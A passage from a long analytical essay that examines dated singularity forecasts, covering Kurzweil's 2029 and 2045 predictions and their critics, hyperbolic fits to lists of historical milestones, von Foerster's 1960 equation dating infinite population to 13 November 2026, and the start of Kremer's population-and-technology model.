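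These rules are much harder than the usual ones. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Judges have little time in five minutes, but plenty in two hours, to test for a long memory, a consistent life story or the ability to learn something new during the conversation.

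Kurzweil concedes that a machine able to pass the Turing test would have to hide its strengths, because solving every mathematical problem instantly would reveal it as a computer. He expects its abilities by then to far exceed those of the best people in most fields. A failure in 2029 might therefore show only that the machine was poor at imitating human limits. A pass would be strong evidence of broad ability in language and common sense, but the test does not cover physical work or research that lasts for months.

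Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks far less eccentric now than it did in 1999, but his reasons for it have held up less well. He expected effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s, and neuroscientists don't have any. Today's AI systems instead learned from huge quantities of text, a possibility he mentioned in 2001 when he predicted that computers would read the world's literature. He was right that a learning system could replace hand-written rules, but apparently wrong that its design would have to come from the brain.

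The two dates are also hard to reconcile. Kurzweil wrote that a machine that reaches the human level "will necessarily soar past it", because it can copy its knowledge instantly and improve its own design. Good's and Vinge's arguments would then put the explosion soon after 2029. Kurzweil's hardware curve puts it in 2045, sixteen years after those machines arrive, as if they hardly changed the pace of chip design.

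### Knees and S-curves

Kurzweil often describes an exponential as having a "knee", a point where it turns sharply upwards, and in 2005 he thought information technology was just beginning to reach it. But an exponential has no special point, which was also the problem with Altman's "moment". The position of the knee depends on the chart's scale, and on a logarithmic scale the knee disappears. Kurzweil's double exponential does bend upwards on a logarithmic chart, but it also has no point where one phase ends and another begins. In 2024, he placed the start of the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s, almost twenty years after the first knee.

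Kurzweil made a similar argument with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. He counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computing since the Second World War and concluded that the world was entering the second half of the chessboard, where the emperor loses his fortune. But 32 doublings is the halfway point only because a chessboard has 64 squares, and technology has no fixed number of doublings.

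Kurzweil accepts the mathematical point, writing in both the essay and the 2005 book that growth rates will remain finite and that the curve contains no discontinuity. He replied that the break will exist from the viewpoint of unenhanced people, whose speed of thought is fixed. This answer is reasonable, since a fixed human standard does pick out a place on the curve. But to date that place, he would need to measure how much change people can follow, and he measures computing power instead. He also expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to keep up, in which case they may never experience a break. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* discusses a version of this problem. If the singularity is the horizon beyond which people cannot predict, the horizon may move forward as they approach it, and then the singularity has no single date.

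A more familiar objection is that exponential growth always turns into an S-curve, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil agreed that this is true of every particular technology. He described Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as an S-curve and predicted that it would end by 2019. But he counted it as only the fifth in a series of computing methods, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each time one method approached its limit, engineers switched to another, and the S-curves together formed a continuing exponential. He calculated that the ultimate limits set by physics are more than a century away.

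The history of computing before 2001 supports this reply and shows that growth need not end when Moore's law does. It does not establish that growth will stay exponential. A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new method multiplies performance by a similar factor in a similar time. If each method takes longer to arrive than the last, or raises maximum performance by a smaller factor, growth falls below exponential. Five past methods are little evidence about the sixth, and a double exponential requires later methods to arrive faster and faster.

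Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes, to take over in the 2010s. They did not, and manufacturers still make nearly all processors from silicon. Engineers kept the price per calculation falling by running many processors in parallel and using less precise arithmetic for neural networks. Kurzweil was right that they would find some way to do so, but the slower doubling time suggests that these methods were less powerful than he had hoped.

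The choice of measure matters here as well. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* lists the quantities Kurzweil plotted in the 2005 book, including memory per dollar, internet hosts, citations in nanotechnology and the clock speed of microprocessors. The rapid rise in clock speeds ended at about the time the book appeared. Kurzweil noted that Intel was turning to parallel chips and argued that total calculations per dollar is the quantity that matters. That is a better measure of computing, but a law about information technology in general should not need a new measure whenever one stalls.

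### Complexity and intelligence

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves said that the law of accelerating returns describes past trends and may not continue to hold. They focused on software, arguing that faster hardware would not be enough for a singularity by 2045 because someone would also have to write programs with human abilities. They thought this would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards that understanding, because the more researchers learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more special cases and new theories they need to explain it. Allen and Greaves expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

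Kurzweil answered them within days in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), with two arguments he had already used. One compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, yet the whole gas follows simple laws. Kurzweil thinks that single research projects likewise succeed or fail by chance while the overall trend in technology remains smooth. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because nobody has derived the law of accelerating returns from the behaviour of engineers in the way that physicists can derive the gas laws from the motion of molecules.

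Kurzweil also argues that the brain is simpler than it appears. He estimated that the human genome, without its repetitions, contains about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of a word processor at the time. The brain's design must fit into that space, so most of its complexity arises later, as repeated structures grow and learn from experience. The genome does limit the size of the design, but a short set of instructions can still be hard to understand, especially when a living cell has to carry it out.

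Fifteen years later, both sides have proved partly wrong. The complexity brake on neuroscience may well exist, since the brain remains poorly understood. But Allen and Greaves were too quick to conclude that it would hold back AI, which they described as brittle and confined to narrow tasks. Developers have since built large language models with broad abilities, using fairly compact learning methods, vast amounts of data and far more computation, without first explaining human thought. The argument still applies to the separate question of whether AI research faces a complexity brake of its own.

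In a 2016 paper, Walsh gave six reasons why the singularity might not happen. They concern runaway self-improvement in general, but several are relevant to Kurzweil's calculation.

Two objections concern how Kurzweil measures machine intelligence. Walsh used Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog to argue that speed and intelligence are different things. He also questioned why the human level should be a tipping point, since nothing in nature makes it special. Kurzweil can reply that the human level matters because human researchers are now improving the machines, but he has no such justification for setting his threshold at a billion times human intelligence.

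Other objections concern the feedback loop. Being good at a task is different from being good at building a machine that does it better, so a machine as clever as its designers might still improve itself slowly. The returns may also diminish. If each generation of machines improved by half as much as the one before, intelligence would approach a ceiling. Kurzweil's model rules this out by assuming constant returns. Economists have since looked for signs of accelerating returns in economic data, and the size of the returns is an open question in models of automated AI research.

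Walsh's other two arguments are about limits. Intelligence may have a natural maximum, as speed does in physics, and some problems are so hard that faster computers barely help. If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with every item added to it, a machine a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more items. Kurzweil's defenders can reasonably say that people rarely need exact solutions to such problems and that great changes could occur well below any limit. Even so, a multiple of computing power may be a poor measure of what a machine can do.

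In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil had already called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and said that the organisation of the software is crucial. Yet his calculation of 2045 includes only hardware and money. It converts calculations per second into "intelligence" at a fixed rate of 10^16 per human being and assumes that the software will be ready in time. AI Impacts objects that he never measured progress in software in a way that allows comparison with hardware, since his evidence is that brain scans and databases were doubling in size every year.

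Recent AI offers Kurzweil some support, because larger training runs have repeatedly produced more capable systems. But the gain in ability from additional computation varies, so a machine with a billion times the computing power of humanity would not necessarily achieve a billion times as much.

### The record of his predictions

Kurzweil and his publishers cite his record as a reason to trust him. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* ends with chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil examined 147 of his predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 per cent that his admirers often quote.

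Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009, and they accepted far fewer of them as true than Kurzweil had. He repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019 in a later chapter, and volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false (*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019: the results*, 2020).

Part of the gap comes from ambiguous wording. A prediction that people will commonly use some device could refer to a laboratory, a rich city or the whole world, and the person who made it will naturally choose the reading that makes it true. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay in the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, describes Kurzweil as good at foreseeing the direction of change, less good at judging how readily society will adopt an invention, and "notoriously reluctant" to admit mistakes.

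The technical forecasts Kurzweil made alongside the date of 2045 were much closer for computing than for other fields. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second around the end of the 2000s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected the same power to cost $1,000 by 2020, which was too low. In 2005 he predicted that biotechnology would let people overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing in the 2010s, and that tabletop machines would make almost any product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s. The cures have not appeared, and neither have the machines so far.

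His forecasts have therefore been most accurate when he extrapolated a measured trend over a few years. To arrive at 2045, he had to extrapolate such a trend over four decades and assume that its growth rate would keep rising. According to his own price data, the rate did not rise in the first two decades.

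## Dates drawn from lists of historical milestones

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil charted acceleration across turning points from the origin of the galaxy to the Internet. He plotted the interval between each one and the next against how long ago it happened, and the intervals shrink from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil used these charts only as illustrations, but other writers have calculated dates from such lists by extending the shrinking intervals until they reach zero.

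### How shrinking intervals give a date

Suppose one turning point falls in the year 700, the next comes 900 years later, and each interval after that is a third as long as the one before.

| Year of turning point | Years until the next | Years left until 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 900 | 1,350 |
| 1600 | 300 | 450 |
| 1900 | 100 | 150 |
| 2000 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 2033.3 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| 2044.4 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

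The intervals add up to 900 + 300 + 100 + … = 900/(1 − 1/3) = 1,350 years, so infinitely many turning points fit in before 2050. Each interval takes up two thirds of the time left until 2050, so the rate of turning points in year t, one divided by the interval, is 1.5/(2050 − t). This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2050.

In this series, the rate at which milestones occur triples with each one. Writers therefore call the same pattern exponential when they plot the rate against milestone number and hyperbolic when they plot it against calendar years.

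### Modis's milestones

Theodore Modis, founder of the forecasting firm Growth Dynamics, compiled the data behind one of Kurzweil's charts. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, including Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, a museum timeline and a list of his own. He sorted the dates into time buckets and took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

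Modis wanted to measure the growth of complexity, for which no accepted measure exists. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all his milestones were equally important. It follows that:

complexity added = constant / time until the next milestone

Complexity in this sense is just another name for the speed at which milestones arrive, since no separate observation enters the formula.

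He then fitted two curves, with the milestone number on the horizontal axis. On the exponential curve, the next three milestones would come at intervals of 13.4, 6.3 and 3 years, and all future milestones would arrive within 26 years. On the logistic curve, the rate of change had peaked in about 1990, and the next milestones would come in 2038, 2083 and 2152. Modis preferred the logistic curve, partly because he found the exponential forecast absurd. He also concluded from the curve's symmetry that the universe was about halfway through its life.

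The logistic curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 for the other, but neither figure is low enough to rule a curve out. The curves differ mainly in the most recent stretch, where the data are weakest. Only Modis's own list and Sagan's dealt with the twentieth century, and the milestones of the last hundred years rest on single entries. A single entry has no spread from which to estimate an error, so Modis gave these milestones the average error of the others.

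About twenty years later, in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis argued that events had favoured the logistic curve. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he had seen none. The logistic curve put the next one in about 2033, earlier than before because he now counted from the Internet milestone of 1995 instead of from 2000. But he soon added AI to his list, and *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026) dates it to 2023. That is ten years before the logistic curve's date for the next milestone and fifteen years after the exponential curve's first. The last three intervals between milestones on the 2026 list are 46, 46 and 28 years. With AI included, the intervals are shrinking again, after two equal ones that looked like the start of a slowdown.

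Modis has also changed his mind about how much complexity AI will add. Modis (2023), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, expected it to add somewhat less than the Internet. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, called the two comparable, and in 2026 he forecast that AI would add more. These judgments carry less weight than they seem to, because under his formula a two-year change in the forecast is enough to reverse the ranking. The Internet's interval lasted 28 years, so if AI dates from 2023, it outranks the Internet as long as the next milestone comes before 2051. Modis expected that milestone in about 2052 when he wrote in 2023, and in about 2050 when he wrote in 2026.

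### Six dates from two lists

Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, compiled a similar list at about the same time without knowing of Modis's. It contains 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov calculated that each interval between transitions was shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.67, and that the series converged in 2004, according to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018).

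Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change in Moscow, fitted the same hyperbola to both lists. His equations for the number of milestones per year are:

Modis's list: 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov's list: 1.886/(2027 − t)

Both fits account for about 99.9 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the rate. Korotayev was struck that two such different lists gave nearly the same equation, and that the date was so close to the one in the 1960 population equation. But he warned in a note that much of the agreement between the dates is coincidence.

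Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted the two lists and obtained much less similar dates.

| List | Fitted by | Date of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis (exponential curve) | by 2026 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |

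Part of the disagreement seems to come from a dating error. Modis counted the ages of his milestones back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues count them back from 2020, which moves the Internet milestone from 1995 to 2015. Correcting this moves their date for Modis's list earlier, to about 2038, which puts 2029 within their 18-year margin. Panov's list does not have this problem, and 2027 is well outside their margin for it.

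Bellina and colleagues also propose a mechanism, taken from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the "adjacent possible". New things arise from combinations of existing ones, and M things can form 2^M − 1 combinations, so each addition roughly doubles the number. The effect is weaker if larger combinations succeed less often. In their fits, each milestone raises the rate of new ones by 67 per cent for Modis's list and by 84 per cent for Panov's. A rate that rises by a fixed percentage with each milestone produces a hyperbola in calendar time. But they chose this model because they knew of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, and it is unclear what it would mean to combine milestones such as the first orangutan and the invention of zero.

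They also argue that the infinity appears only because the equation treats time as continuous. A model that advances in fixed steps, such as one year, indeed never becomes infinite at a finite date. But their own forecast jumps from one milestone to the next. It places the next two in 2045 and 2065, and they point out that the second falls after the supposed singularity. Each interval in the forecast is the previous one divided by 1.51, so the intervals still add up to a finite total, and the method only postpones the singularity to about 2103, or 2083 with the corrected ages.

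These writers also disagree about what the date means. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, expects a "crucial global polyfurcation", a branching into several possible futures, around the middle of the century. Korotayev expects the long acceleration to give way to a slowdown, as it already has in population growth. In a later interview, HSE University's *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, he placed one singularity in 2018 and another in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. Bellina and colleagues think neither reading follows from the fit. Only an outside limit such as scarce resources would cause a slowdown, and their equations contain no such limit, so the date does not show when one will take effect. They are right about this, and the same is true of Korotayev's equations.

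### Why such lists so often form a straight line

Everyone who compiles a list of milestones chooses them with hindsight. Modis's canonical list begins with the Big Bang, then narrows to life on Earth, then to mammals, apes, humans and finally the technology of industrial countries. The first orangutan counts as a milestone because orangutans are related to us. Sandberg's warning about the bias towards recent events also applies, so the milestones on a list may be closer together near the present even if the world is not changing faster.

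Sagan's list shows how much the spacing of milestones depends on the compiler. His calendar compresses the history of the universe into one year, so each second represents nearly 500 years, and for recent history he chose roughly one entry per second. His last eleven entries, from the first dynasties of Egypt and Sumer to the present, are therefore 400 to 500 years apart. Those entries alone show no acceleration over the past 5,000 years. Modis recognised this and treated it as a distortion. Yet his own buckets grow longer in proportion to their age, and he chose them so that each would hold one cluster of dates. He said that the clusters had suggested the buckets, but having one milestone per bucket still guarantees intervals that shrink steadily towards the present.

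The charts make the pattern look more exact than it is. Korotayev plotted the rate of milestones against the time left before the singularity, with logarithmic scales on both axes. If a compiler scattered dates at random but evenly along a logarithmic timeline, the typical interval would be a fixed fraction of the time left, and the points would still lie around a straight line with a slope of −1. Korotayev's exponents of 1.003 and 1.01 are therefore what we should expect from any list with this spacing, whatever events are on it.

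A fit of 99.9 per cent is also less impressive when the intervals range from billions of years to decades, because errors of 30 or 40 per cent barely show on a chart covering that range. By Korotayev's equation, the milestone after the first mammals should have come about 102 million years later, but Modis's list puts it 71 million years later. The milestone after the first stone tools should have come 1.07 million years later, but the list puts it 1.65 million years later.

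These errors matter because the fit is supposed to yield a date accurate to a few years. An interval of a million years is too long to distinguish 2029 from 2129, so only the last few entries determine the date. The table below keeps Korotayev's constant of 2.054 and shows when the curve would become infinite if it matched one interval exactly. The last row uses Modis's date for AI.

| Interval | Length in years | Implied date |
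|---|---|---|
| Invention of zero and fall of Rome (560) to Renaissance (1461) | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance to Industrial Revolution (1775) | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution to modern physics (1900) | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics to DNA and the transistor (1950) | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA and the transistor to the Internet (1995) | 45 | 2042 |
| Internet to AI (2023) | 28 | 2053 |

The date of 2029 is a compromise between rows whose implied dates differ by decades, even within the past two centuries. Moving the later milestone in any row by one year moves that row's implied date by two years.

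### How independent the lists are

Defenders of the method reply that different people, using different sources, have reached the same result. Nazaretyan cites separate calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers. Korotayev, who is sympathetic to the general idea, rejects that account because Graeme Snooks, the Australian, never calculated a singularity, Kurzweil fitted no curve to his milestones, and Panov's own date was 2004.

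Korotayev's comparison of Modis and Panov is a better argument. The two men shared no sources, and most of Panov's were in Russian. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has about the same name and date on both lists. Modis lists ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and Panov lists seven, and few of them match. Korotayev himself had doubted the choice and dating of many milestones, and says he took the lists seriously only when he saw how closely their equations agreed.

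Two lists of largely different events may also fall on the same line because of how people space out a history of everything, rather than because a law governs the events. Modis and Panov had separate bibliographies, but both were educated in twentieth-century science, wrote around 2000, and set out to find the great steps that led to their own society.

The lists are also most alike in their latest milestones, which determine the forecast date. Each has a milestone in 1950 and another in the 1990s, the Internet for Modis and the end of the communist bloc for Panov. It is therefore hardly surprising that the same curve gives dates two years apart. A more convincing test would use lists by people, including some with no interest in human ancestry, who had agreed in advance on what counts as a milestone but did not know what the lists were for.

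### What a date in the late 2020s requires

Taken literally, Korotayev's equation for Modis's list implies that each interval between milestones takes up slightly less than half of the time left before 2029. After the Internet in 1995, milestones should have come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the summer of 2026. The next would be due in late 2027, followed by infinitely many in 2028. The equation for Panov's list implies an even faster sequence, with transitions in about 2010, 2019, 2023 and 2025 and many more during 2026.

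Each of these events would have to be as important as the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing. Modis counts only one since 1995. Listing the smartphone, the breakthrough in machine learning, the chatbot and the AI agent separately would give four, but then the Industrial Revolution should also be split into the steam engine, the spinning machine and the railway, which would shorten the earlier intervals too.

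Korotayev does not take the equation literally, and his prediction of a slowdown is harder to test. A slowdown would make the next interval longer than the last, so if AI is the latest milestone, nothing comparable could happen before 2051.

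## The 1960 equation that dated infinite population to 13 November 2026

Korotayev's milestone curves converge close to a date that three researchers at the University of Illinois published in 1960. In the Science article *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They worked from the number of people alive, which requires no judgement about what counts as a milestone. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

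### From coalitions to an equation

A population of fruit flies in a milk bottle follows a logistic curve because the flies compete for food and space as they multiply. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they communicate. They explained the difference in terms of game theory. Animals that cannot communicate play a game against one another in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can instead form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player whose opponent is nature. Each additional person makes the coalition more effective, so a larger population should grow at a faster rate.

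Let N be the population and a its "productivity", meaning births minus deaths per person per year. The article assumes that productivity rises with population:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

dN/dt = aN = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k. If k is 1, the curve is a simple hyperbola. N becomes infinite at t₀, the date the article calls "doomsday".

Any process that makes the growth rate rise with population in this way produces the same curve, so a good fit would not show that coalitions were the cause.

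### The fit and its stated error

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, out of encyclopedias, almanacs, United Nations publications and scholarly books. They discarded figures that seemed to be copies of others and left 1958 out of the calculation. The method of least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest squared deviations from the data, gave them three values:

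- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The formula is therefore:

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically deviated from it by about 7 per cent. (The article prints a₀ as 5.5 × 10^−12, which is right only if k is exactly 1. With k = 0.99 it should be 4.3 × 10^−12, but the slip does not affect the date.)

The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. The margin of error of five and a half years is too wide to support a specific day. It also reflects only the scatter of the data around the curve and assumes that population will stay on the curve.

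Von Foerster and colleagues defended the extrapolation by noting that it went only 4 per cent beyond their last observation in time, but in population it went from 3 billion people to infinity. They also claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that by 1960 the margin was about 10 years. As a share of the time remaining, the margin shrank only from about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth to about a seventh for Napoleon and in 1960. These tests compare the date each ruler would have predicted with the date fitted in 1960, which no event had confirmed.

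Applied to the past, the formula gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is conceivable. It also gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The article acknowledges that its assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

### How seriously the authors meant it

The article's best-known line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death but "will be squeezed to death". The formula gives about 200 billion people on 1 January 2026, and one for every square metre of land about eleven hours before population becomes infinite. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen and was using the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat does temperature. The article estimates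 that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half.

Von Foerster had trained as a stage magician, and he stayed deadpan throughout. For *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern searched von Foerster's papers and found that an earlier draft had humanity "choke" to death, and that von Foerster alone wrote the replies to the letters Science published, although the replies carried all three names. Some critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and von Foerster defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. He wrote a withering rebuttal of one letter before learning that its author had been joking.

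The title of a 1962 reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", names a distinction that matters for judging the article. A projection works out what follows if a trend continues, so slower growth cannot refute it. The article's subtitle is a projection because it includes the condition "if it grows as it has grown". But the text also contains a forecast, "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and readers took it as one. In *‘Doomsday’* (1966), a Reuters item in the New Zealand newspaper Press, the scientist Robert White-Stevens predicted "standing room only" for the same day, with 50 billion people instead of an infinite number.

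### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (*Science*, 1975) and Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (*Science*, 1987) checked the forecast, and both found population above the curve. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists both notes among the contributions to the debate. The table below compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

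| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

SciTechDaily reports that the equation did better than most demographers' projections until around 1993, when population began to fall behind it. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has population ahead of the equation in 1994, halfway between the 1960 article and its doomsday. The two accounts hardly conflict, because the equation and the population estimates both give about 5.6 billion for the start of 1994. By July 1997, when Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* put world population at 5.8 billion, the equation gave 6.3 billion.

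Serrin and Umpleby compared population levels, which were slow to show that growth had fallen behind the equation. The differential equation also gives the growth rate for a population of a given size. For the 4.1 billion people alive in 1975, it gives 2.2 per cent a year, but actual growth was about 1.9 per cent. For 5 billion in 1987, it gives 2.7 per cent, but actual growth was about 1.8 per cent. When Umpleby found that population was still ahead of schedule, its growth rate was already a third below the predicted rate. Population was above the curve only because it had grown unusually fast in the 1950s and 1960s. If the equation had still held, that lead would have moved doomsday earlier, to about 2021 based on the 1975 population.

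The distinction between rates and levels also explains why writers date the break so differently. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes a gap that became evident in the late 1970s, which is too early for the level but about right for the growth rate. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?*, published on 13 November 2026, the growth rate had peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963. The biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, said that von Foerster's picture was correct just as it stopped being correct, and that nobody knew this at the time.

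### Why growth slowed

Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population growth had accelerated because better medicine, hygiene and food production kept more children alive, not because families were choosing to have more. This sort of acceleration has a limit, because the growth rate cannot exceed the birth rate even if nobody dies. In the early 1960s there were roughly 35 births a year for every thousand people, which would have allowed growth of at most 3.5 per cent. The formula requires that rate by 1998. To stay on the curve after that, people would have needed to have more and more children.

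The global birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the usual explanations: family planning, women's education, better access to contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, since parents no longer needed many births to be confident that some of their children would survive. In the *Science* article's argument, cooperation and technology make population grow ever faster, but they also gave parents reasons, such as lower child mortality, to want smaller families.

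Von Foerster and colleagues expected that halving the birth rate would stop population growth. Population is still rising because death rates have also fallen and past growth left the world with many young adults. The researchers had foreseen part of this and warned that controlling population would become harder as the gap between births and deaths widened.

### Yakovenko's four phases

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted the reciprocal of population, 1/N, instead of population itself. If population follows a simple hyperbola, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the singularity date, so the chart shows both the shape of the growth and the date. The 1960 article had plotted population against the time left until doomsday on logarithmic scales, which requires choosing a date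 before drawing the chart.

Yakovenko found four phases where the 1960 article had fitted one curve.

| Period | Pattern of growth | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | Exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | None |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 | Increasingly faster than exponential | Infinite in 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | Hyperbolic | Infinite in 2030 |
| After 2000 | Slowing | Peak in 2030 |

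The hyperbolic phase largely confirms the 1960 result, since it gives a date only a few years later. But the phase before it fits poorly with the story about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. In Yakovenko's data, growth over the preceding eleven thousand years pointed to infinite population in 3130, about eleven centuries after the date that Elizabeth could supposedly have predicted to within 110 years. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, which moved population onto a second curve that also leads to infinity, and it left that curve much later, when growth slowed.

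Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He notes that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population between 1700 and 2000. This does not establish the cause, because any two quantities that follow the same curve will be proportional. Also, coal was still a minor fuel almost everywhere outside Britain in 1700.

Even within the hyperbolic phase, the date is uncertain by more than ± 5.5 years. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, using data up to 2000, tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and obtained exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. He considers all three decent fits to the data they had. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), Nielsen gives 2037 and thinks that population began to leave the curve around 1950, beginning with a small boost.

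For the last phase, Yakovenko replaced the infinity with a peak:

N = 2.63 × 10^11/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030 this is nearly the same as the hyperbola, but close to 2030 the 32² keeps the denominator above zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He expects a limit because the time scale of growth on a hyperbola equals the time left until the singularity, and he argues that this scale cannot shrink much below a human lifetime.

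That is a sensible reason for the hyperbola to end, but it does not support this particular peak. The formula is symmetrical around 2030, so the decline after that year mirrors the rise before it regardless of the data. It also puts the peak growth rate at about 1.6 per cent in 1998, 35 years after the actual peak and well below it. Bergetoons' *Got Any Plans Next Weekend?* (2026), a cartoonist's blog that reprints the *Pogo* comic strips about the 1960 forecast, puts world population in November 2026 at over 8.3 billion, already above Yakovenko's maximum. The World Bank figures Yakovenko used are slightly lower, but population is still growing by about 70 million a year, so they will soon pass his maximum as well. The United Nations projection that Origo cites peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084. Yakovenko allows that his peak could come a decade or two late.

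### A close fit and a changed mechanism

On 13 November 2026 the world's population was about 4 per cent of the 200 billion that the formula gives for the start of that year. The forecast failed even though, unlike most singularity forecasts, it predicted a countable quantity from two thousand years of data, with an explicit equation and a stated error. A curve can match the past for centuries and then fail because the process that produced it has changed, and this change cannot be predicted from how well the curve fits.

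The three researchers used world population totals so that local fluctuations and migration would largely cancel out. But this also hid a warning sign, which was that birth rates in much of Europe and North America had already fallen a long way by 1960 as those regions grew richer. Future population depended on how many children people would want, which the totals didn't measure. The demographer Peter McDonald told ABC News, as IBTimes UK reports, that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

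The equation's failure is much weaker evidence about quantities that do not depend on births. Economic output can keep accelerating while population levels off if something other than additional people drives it. Michael Kremer's model of population and technology relies on additional people, so the fall in birth rates is directly relevant to it. Hyperbolic models of AI research replace those people with machines, which developers can copy without waiting for a generation to grow up.

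## Projections from the long history of world output

In the 1960 equation, population growth speeds up as population rises, but the article explained this only with a loose argument about coalitions. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gave an economic explanation, in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history more output fed more people. Other researchers have looked for the same acceleration in gross world product (GWP), the world economy's total annual output, and have used it to date the next break in growth.

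### Kremer's loop

Let p be population and A the level of technology. Kremer's simplest model has three steps:

1. Output is Ap^α. Land is fixed, so α is below 1 and each additional worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is A/p^(1−α).
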